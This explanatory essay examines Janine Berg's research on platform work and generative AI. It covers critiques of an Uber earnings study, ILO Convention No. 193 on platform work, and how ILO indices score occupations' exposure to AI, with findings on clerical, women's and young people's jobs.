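In *Too Good to Be True?* (2019), Berg and Hannah Johnston, then a doctoral candidate, objected that the study overestimated earnings because it used outdated data and left out some of drivers' costs. Uber drivers pay for their own fuel, for instance, and costs above $6.14 an hour would erase an Uber driver's advantage over the taxi figure. Berg and Johnston also criticised the study for using employed taxi drivers as the comparison, although most taxi drivers are independent.

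Their other main objection was to the survey. Few drivers had responded, and Berg and Johnston suspected that dissatisfied drivers had not done so because they feared consequences. *A leading economist who took Uber’s money and delivered favorable results* (2018), by the economics journalist Norbert Häring, reproduced the question behind the 79% figure. Drivers had to choose between employee status, with a minimum wage and benefits but no freedom over their schedule, and contractor status, with that freedom but no minimum wage or benefits. American law lets employers offer flexible hours, so the question left out an option that many drivers might have preferred, employee status with a flexible schedule.

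Hall and Krueger defended their work in the same issue of the journal, in a six-page *Reply to the Comment by Berg and Johnston*.

Later research mostly supports Berg and Johnston on pay. *App-Based Workers Speak* (2021), a report from the American workers' rights group NELP, lists estimates of $9.21 an hour for Uber drivers nationally and $14.17 in New York City. These studies cover different places and periods, so they can't show exactly how far off the original figure was.

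The objection to the survey question is also strong, but it doesn't eliminate the trade-off. A company that must pay the minimum wage for waiting time has a reason to limit how many drivers log on during quiet hours. Berg's own 2016 proposal relied on employers to plan work in advance and hire fewer people. Employees could have flexible hours, but perhaps not the complete freedom that contractors have.

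### The case for international rules

In 2016 Berg mostly looked to national governments to enforce labour law. She recognised that clients could send tasks to countries with lower minimum wages, but pointed out that many tasks need good English or local knowledge.

In 2019 Berg made a case for international regulation in "Digital labour platforms: a need for international regulation?", an article she wrote with Uma Rani and the legal scholar Miriam Cherry of Saint Louis University. The 2018 report had already described much of the problem. The platform, client and worker may be in three different countries, so going to a local labour court is unrealistic. A dispute over a task worth a few cents can also take longer than the task itself.

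The argument is stronger for crowdwork than for taxi rides or deliveries. A driver has to be in the same city as the passenger, so national law can apply to the work, whereas a client can send receipts to workers almost anywhere. Common rules could limit competition based on worse treatment of workers, but they would not remove differences in minimum wages.

Others at the ILO also continued this work. According to Stephany and Lehdonvirta (2021), in *The role of digital labour platforms in transforming the world of work*, Uma Rani led the ILO's 2021 flagship report on platforms. In that report, Guy Ryder, then the ILO's Director-General, called for international policy discussions and coordination.

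### From platforms to ordinary workplaces

Algorithmic management is older than digital labour platforms. Berg and colleagues noted that shops in North America began using software to schedule shifts in the 1980s and 1990s. In many warehouses, an automated voice tells workers through a headset which products to collect, and the system monitors their performance.

These workers are often employees already, so correcting their legal status would not solve the problem. Software can set an exhausting pace even for a warehouse worker with a permanent contract. Berg's 2023 article with Francis Green, Laura Nurski and David Spencer on European industrial relations (the dealings between employers, workers and their representatives) therefore deals with job quality, which includes pay, security, hours, autonomy, workload and safety.

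Workers in ordinary workplaces, such as warehouses, share an employer and can bargain over how it uses monitoring data. This is harder for crowdworkers, who are scattered across countries and may never learn who their clients are. But bargaining helps workers only if they have representatives with enough power and technical knowledge to negotiate. Berg's later proposals for limits on workplace AI address the same problem.

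### Convention No. 193

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Conference adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and the United Kingdom, Argentina and Chile were among those that abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), a campaign group that had pressed for strong protections.

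The Convention covers work done online and in person. Governments that ratify it must make sure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they work and how they are paid. Eurofound (2026), the EU agency for living and working conditions, notes that the Convention neither bans self-employment nor requires countries to treat all platform workers as employees.

Some rights apply whatever a worker's status, including collective bargaining, protection from discrimination and a safe workplace. The ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026) says the Convention also extends protections on deactivation, when a platform closes a worker's account, to people who aren't employees. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, not counting tips, but governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed. Many of the crowdworkers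 in Berg's surveys would therefore gain little pay from the Convention unless their governments went further or classified them as employees.

Platforms must also tell workers how automated systems monitor them and affect their access to work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm them, including refusals to pay, and for a review of those decisions with appropriate human involvement. This could help the person whose correct receipt the software rejected, though a platform might argue that losing a few cents is not significant.

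Berg's surveys documented several of the problems that the Convention addresses, but that doesn't mean she helped design it. The ILO's Governing Body put the subject on the Conference agenda in 2023, and governments, employers and workers negotiated the text in 2025 and 2026.

During the negotiations, employers' representatives and a few governments argued for less prescriptive rules. Human Rights Watch saw this as an attempt to limit workers' rights. The employers had a reasonable point that platform work varies, and a rule designed for taxi drivers may not suit people who transcribe receipts. The Convention leaves countries considerable freedom in how they carry it out.

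The ILO had also planned a Recommendation with more detailed guidance on putting the Convention into practice, but the negotiators ran out of time to finish it.

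## What do Berg's studies of generative AI find, and what does she conclude from them?

Berg and her co-authors find that generative AI could change many more jobs than it could replace, and that clerical jobs, many held by women, are the most exposed. Berg concludes that the effects on workers depend largely on how governments and employers manage the change. The ranking of occupations by exposure is more reliable than the estimated percentages of jobs affected worldwide, and neither can show how many people will lose their jobs.

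### Paweł Gmyrek's role

Paweł Gmyrek, a senior researcher at the ILO, is the first-listed author of both main studies. The ILO news release *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* names Gmyrek as lead author of the 2025 study. A profile from Infoshare, a Polish technology conference, describes Gmyrek as a social scientist who combines economics with data science.

It is less certain how the authors divided the work. Bustos Iliescu's *Generative AI and jobs* describes a webinar at which Gmyrek explained how they had used an AI model to score tasks, while Berg discussed policy and argued that retraining should not be left to individual workers. This suggests that Gmyrek led the scoring and Berg contributed more on labour markets and policy. But speakers may split a talk for convenience, and Berg has also presented the scoring method.

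### How the 2023 study scored jobs

Exposure is the degree to which generative AI could in principle do the tasks of an occupation. In *Generative AI and jobs* (2023), Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond estimated it using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They extended Eloundou and colleagues' method to a broader range of countries, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

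The researchers started from ISCO-08, the International Standard Classification of Occupations, which sorts the world's jobs into 436 detailed occupations with lists of tasks. They asked GPT-4 to score each of 3,123 tasks from 0 to 1 for how far GPT technology could automate it, and to justify the score. *Generative AI and Jobs*, the study's 2025 journal version by Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, gives the example of primary school teachers, for whom preparing lesson plans scored 0.60 and keeping discipline in the classroom scored 0.15. The project used about $600 of a research credit from OpenAI, with which the researchers had no affiliation.

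For each occupation, the researchers calculated the average score and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average. They then applied two rules:

- An occupation has automation potential, meaning that AI could do most of its tasks, if its average is above 0.6 and stays above 0.5 after subtracting the standard deviation.
- It has augmentation potential, meaning that AI could do some tasks while people keep the rest, if its average is below 0.4 but rises above 0.5 after adding the standard deviation.

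Suppose a booking clerk has four tasks, with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average leaves 0.70, so the job has automation potential. A sports coach's tasks score 0.9 for writing training plans and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 for the other three. The average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, which add up to 0.67. This job has augmentation potential, because AI could write the plans while the coach still runs the training.

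Some jobs fit neither rule. A job with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 has a high average of 0.65, but subtracting the standard deviation of 0.25 leaves 0.40. Gmyrek and colleagues called jobs with a high average and a wide spread "the big unknown" because AI could either automate or augment them.

The method counts every task equally, however long it takes. The coach's result would be the same even if writing plans took up most of the week and AI could therefore do most of the work. The researchers chose equal weights because they lacked detailed data on how long tasks take in different countries.

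Finally, they combined the scores with employment data. Only 59 countries had figures for all the detailed occupations, so they used broader occupational groups to make estimates for the rest of the world.

### What the 2023 study found

Berg's figure of 2.3%, the share of the world's jobs with automation potential, comes from this study. Roughly six times as many jobs had augmentation potential. Gmyrek and colleagues rated 24% of clerical tasks as highly exposed and another 58% as moderately exposed, while in every other broad occupational group at most 4% of tasks were highly exposed. Because so many clerical workers are women, 3.7% of women's jobs had automation potential, compared with 1.4% of men's.

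The "big unknown" covered another 16.2% of employment, or 553 million people. That is about seven times the 2.3% with automation potential, so the smaller figure on its own is more reassuring than the full results. The researchers wrote that policymakers should not read the study as "a calming voice".

In high-income countries, 5.5% of employment had the potential to be automated, compared with 0.4% in low-income ones. The shares that AI could augment were much closer, at 13.4% and 10.4%, but workers need electricity, internet access and a computer to benefit. In her interview with UNRIC, Berg cited a study of Latin America by Gmyrek and a World Bank co-author, which found that nearly half of the jobs there that AI could augment did not involve using a computer.

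In 2026 the ILO and the World Bank published a follow-up covering 135 countries. It found that in poorer countries, people in jobs vulnerable to automation are often already online, while many of those who could benefit from AI are not. Job losses could therefore come before productivity gains.

Poor countries could also miss out on many future clerical jobs if firms use AI instead. Clerical employment usually grows as a country becomes richer, and it has been an important route into better work for women. Layoff figures would not capture this loss because the jobs would never have been created.

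### What changed in the 2025 index

The second study, *Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), relied less on an AI model's judgement. The ILO produced it with NASK, a Polish national research institute. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), who used the study's index in their own research, report in *The Jagged Global Economy* that the team began with 29,753 tasks from Polish occupational data. The team asked 1,640 workers to rate the automation potential of a representative sample of 2,861 tasks, and experts reviewed the ratings. The team then trained a model on the adjusted ratings to predict scores for the remaining tasks, and combined these into scores for the ISCO-08 occupations.

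The index also replaced the split between automation and augmentation with four levels of exposure. One in four jobs worldwide falls into an exposed occupation. The share is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) used the figure in its headline, though the headline went on to say that transformation was the real risk. One in four is not an update of the 2.3% figure, because it includes jobs with much lower exposure. The closest comparison is with the highest of the four levels:

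| Group | 2023 study: automation potential | 2025 index: highest exposure level |
|---|---|---|
| Women, worldwide | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Men, worldwide | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Women, high-income countries | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| Men, high-income countries | 2.9% | 3.5% |

In the ILO interview *Generative AI at work*, Gmyrek said the figures for high-income countries were increasing. Some of the increase may be because the newer study measured exposure differently, but AI's progress probably explains part of it too. Exposure grew in jobs such as application programming and financial analysis, where AI had become more capable. Clerical jobs remained the most exposed, although Gmyrek said many clerical tasks had proved harder to automate in practice than in theory.

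### Women's jobs

On 5 March 2026 the ILO published a brief on generative AI and gender equality by Berg, Anam Butt and others. According to the ILO, 29% of female-dominated occupations are exposed to generative AI, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones. In the highest exposure categories, the figures are 16% and 3%.

These are shares of occupations, not of workers, so an occupation with a thousand workers counts as much as one with a million. Some news reports wrongly referred to 29% of female-dominated "jobs". 7News also reports a figure of 28% for mixed occupations, almost the same as for female-dominated ones. At the broadest level, then, male-dominated occupations such as construction and the manual trades stand out for their low exposure. Female-dominated work is more distinctive at the highest levels of exposure because it includes secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks.

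Women are more exposed than men in 88% of the countries in the brief. Murugan and colleagues found the same in 126 of 138 countries. They used the ILO's occupation scores, so their result is not independent, but it helps explain the exceptions. In India and Pakistan, for example, more women work in agriculture, where exposure is low. Cerquitelli (2026), in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, used a different dataset and also found that female-dominated occupations are more exposed to language models, while male-dominated ones are more exposed to broader AI innovation.

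The release puts exposure in high-income countries at 41% of jobs, compared with 34% in the 2025 index, and doesn't explain the difference. The figure for low-income countries is still 11%. The brief may use newer data, other countries or a wider definition of exposure. The 41% might also refer only to women's jobs, which the surrounding sentences discuss. The two figures therefore don't show that exposure rose by seven points in a year.

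Exposure also leaves out other ways AI may affect women. Seo and Chung argue in *When AI Met Gender* that women use generative AI less, partly because care work leaves them less time to learn it, and that others judge them less competent when they do use it. Butt made a related point when the brief came out, saying that AI was "not entering a neutral labour market".

### What Berg wants governments and employers to do

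Berg's main message to policymakers is that exposure to generative AI is not the same as impact. She began her slides for a November 2024 talk, *Generative AI and jobs* (Berg, 2024), with this point and added that the real effect would be much smaller than the share of jobs potentially affected. In her slides for a workshop on labour rights in the Americas, also titled *Generative AI and jobs* (Berg, 2025), she argued that AI would transform more jobs than it made redundant. She thinks whether this is good or bad for workers depends on how the process is managed.

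Berg wants employers to try redeploying and training workers whose jobs are at risk before dismissing them. She also calls for income support and for investment in sectors that could provide good new jobs, such as care.

Most of her proposals, however, are about people who keep their jobs. Employers can use AI for algorithmic management as well as to help workers with tasks. Berg's 2024 slides quote a worker whose job had become worse because they often knew how to fix a caller's problem but no longer had permission to change the equipment. Her 2023 article on job quality raised similar concerns about digital technology in general.

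Berg proposes three kinds of protection:

- Prohibitions would stop employers from monitoring workers outside work, in places such as bathrooms, or in private conversations, especially with their representatives.
- Workers would help design and introduce new systems, with a chance to give feedback and have the systems changed. Berg considers job security fundamental to this.
- Collective bargaining would deal with risks specific to a sector or occupation.

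The prohibitions are the easiest to defend because they don't depend on forecasts about AI. They also protect workers without a union. Collective bargaining can produce more suitable rules, since a hospital and a call centre need different ones. But many countries have let it weaken, as Berg argued in her 2015 book on inequality.

A Polish survey from late 2024 gives some support for involving workers. In the ILO interview, Gmyrek said that where employers had introduced AI in consultation with staff, most workers used it and two thirds wanted to use it more. At firms without such dialogue, 41% firmly opposed adopting it. Firms that consult their staff may also be better employers in other ways, so the survey can't show that consultation changed workers' views. Also, only 9.4% of workers reported that their employer had officially introduced such tools.

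### How reliable are the exposure scores?

The 2023 results depend heavily on GPT-4. Gmyrek and colleagues tested its consistency by having it score five tasks 100 times each. The scores barely varied, but this doesn't show that they were accurate.

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues gave nine AI models the same tasks and instructions. The share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 for exposure ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The models' rankings of jobs by exposure were much more similar, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 (1 would mean identical rankings). Francis Green, who wrote the job quality article with Berg, is one of the authors.

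Henseke and colleagues asked about time savings, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the ILO's. Their result still casts serious doubt on the 2.3% figure, which comes from applying fixed cut-offs to one model's scores. Slightly higher scores could have moved many occupations across the cut-offs. The finding that clerical work is more exposed than other work is more reliable, because it depends on how occupations rank.

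*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) states the general objection in its title. The 2025 index partly answers it by using workers' ratings and expert review. But the raters assessed Polish tasks, and the ILO's study with the World Bank found that people with the same job title do different tasks in different countries.

Averaging the scores causes another difficulty. Murugan and colleagues describe the criticism that tasks in a job often depend on one another. If a person still has to do one essential step, automating the others may not eliminate the job. Automation could therefore affect two occupations with the same average score very differently.

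The scores also go out of date. Gmyrek and colleagues considered their 2.3% estimate an upper bound because GPT-4 probably overstated how easily firms could use the technology. Berg's phrase "at most 2.3%" is therefore plausible for systems like GPT-4, but not for the AI agents of 2026, which can carry out long series of computer tasks with little supervision. The researchers expected improvements in AI to increase both automation and augmentation potential, but thought the broad pattern would hold for some years.

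Exposure seems to predict where people use AI. Murugan and colleagues found that a difference of 0.10 in countries' average exposure was associated with 12 times as much use per person of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This is only modest support for the exposure scores, because richer countries have both more office work and better access to technology. The finding also doesn't show whether the people using AI keep their jobs.

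### Has AI begun to reduce employment?

Evidence up to 2026 doesn't show a general collapse in employment, which is consistent with Berg's view that there would be no "jobs apocalypse". There is more reason to worry about young people. In an ILO report from August 2026, 6.1% of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 were in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. According to Altiorem's *Global employment trends for youth 2026*, the share was 14.3% in high-income countries and 0.9% in low-income ones.

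HRD's *Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption* quotes the report's calculation that if 10% of the exposed jobs disappeared, 5.6 million young workers would have to change jobs, become unemployed or leave the labour force. This is an illustration, not a forecast, as the report had no evidence for the 10% figure. The headline of Swissinfo's *AI inhibits job prospects of young people, says Geneva-based ILO* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the ILO's Sukti Dasgupta, who told People Matters that the direct impact on jobs was "still unclear" but the risks should not be underestimated. Youth unemployment worldwide had risen only from 12.3% in 2023 to 12.4% in 2025, according to The Star's *Joblessness among the youth edges higher* (2026).

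A worldwide average could easily hide losses in a few occupations. Murugan and colleagues cite studies by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and by Tucker that link AI exposure to falling employment. *Global Youth Employment Trends* (2026), from the Loeb Center, a college careers office, reports that young workers' employment in exposed roles fell 13% between 2022 and 2026, mostly because firms hired fewer people. That figure is second-hand and does not prove that AI caused the fall. In Chen's *AI's Impact on Jobs Is Overstated, ILO Chief Economist Says*, Ekkehard Ernst, the ILO's chief macroeconomist, accepted that AI was making it harder for young software engineers to find work, but considered such cases relatively minor.

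Other research suggests that something else was already hurting these occupations. Henseke and colleagues found that pay in more exposed British occupations had fallen relative to pay in less exposed ones, but the decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports the same timing. Online job adverts also fell more in exposed occupations after 2022, but that link disappeared once Henseke and colleagues allowed for separate trends in jobs that people can do remotely. They also cite work by Lambert and Schindler that attributes the decline in early-career hiring to remote work instead of AI.

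These findings weaken the claim that AI has already caused large losses, but they don't rule out smaller ones. A decline that began before 2022 could have had a different cause afterwards, and AI exposure overlaps so much with remote work that their effects are hard to separate.

Gmyrek answers that employment statistics react slowly, while exposure gives a clearer idea of the changes likely in the medium term. That is a good reason to keep measuring exposure, but it also means that stable employment in 2026 can't confirm that AI will mostly transform jobs, since large losses might not have shown up yet. When the gender brief came out, Berg said that the impact on women's jobs was "not predetermined" and that the right policies could avoid reinforcing discrimination.

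Redeployment before dismissal and consultation with existing staff protect people who already have a job, but they don't help a young graduate whom a firm never hires because AI now does the junior work. Berg's proposals for training and for investment in care could help young people, but governments would have to pay for them, and a union can't negotiate them with a single employer.
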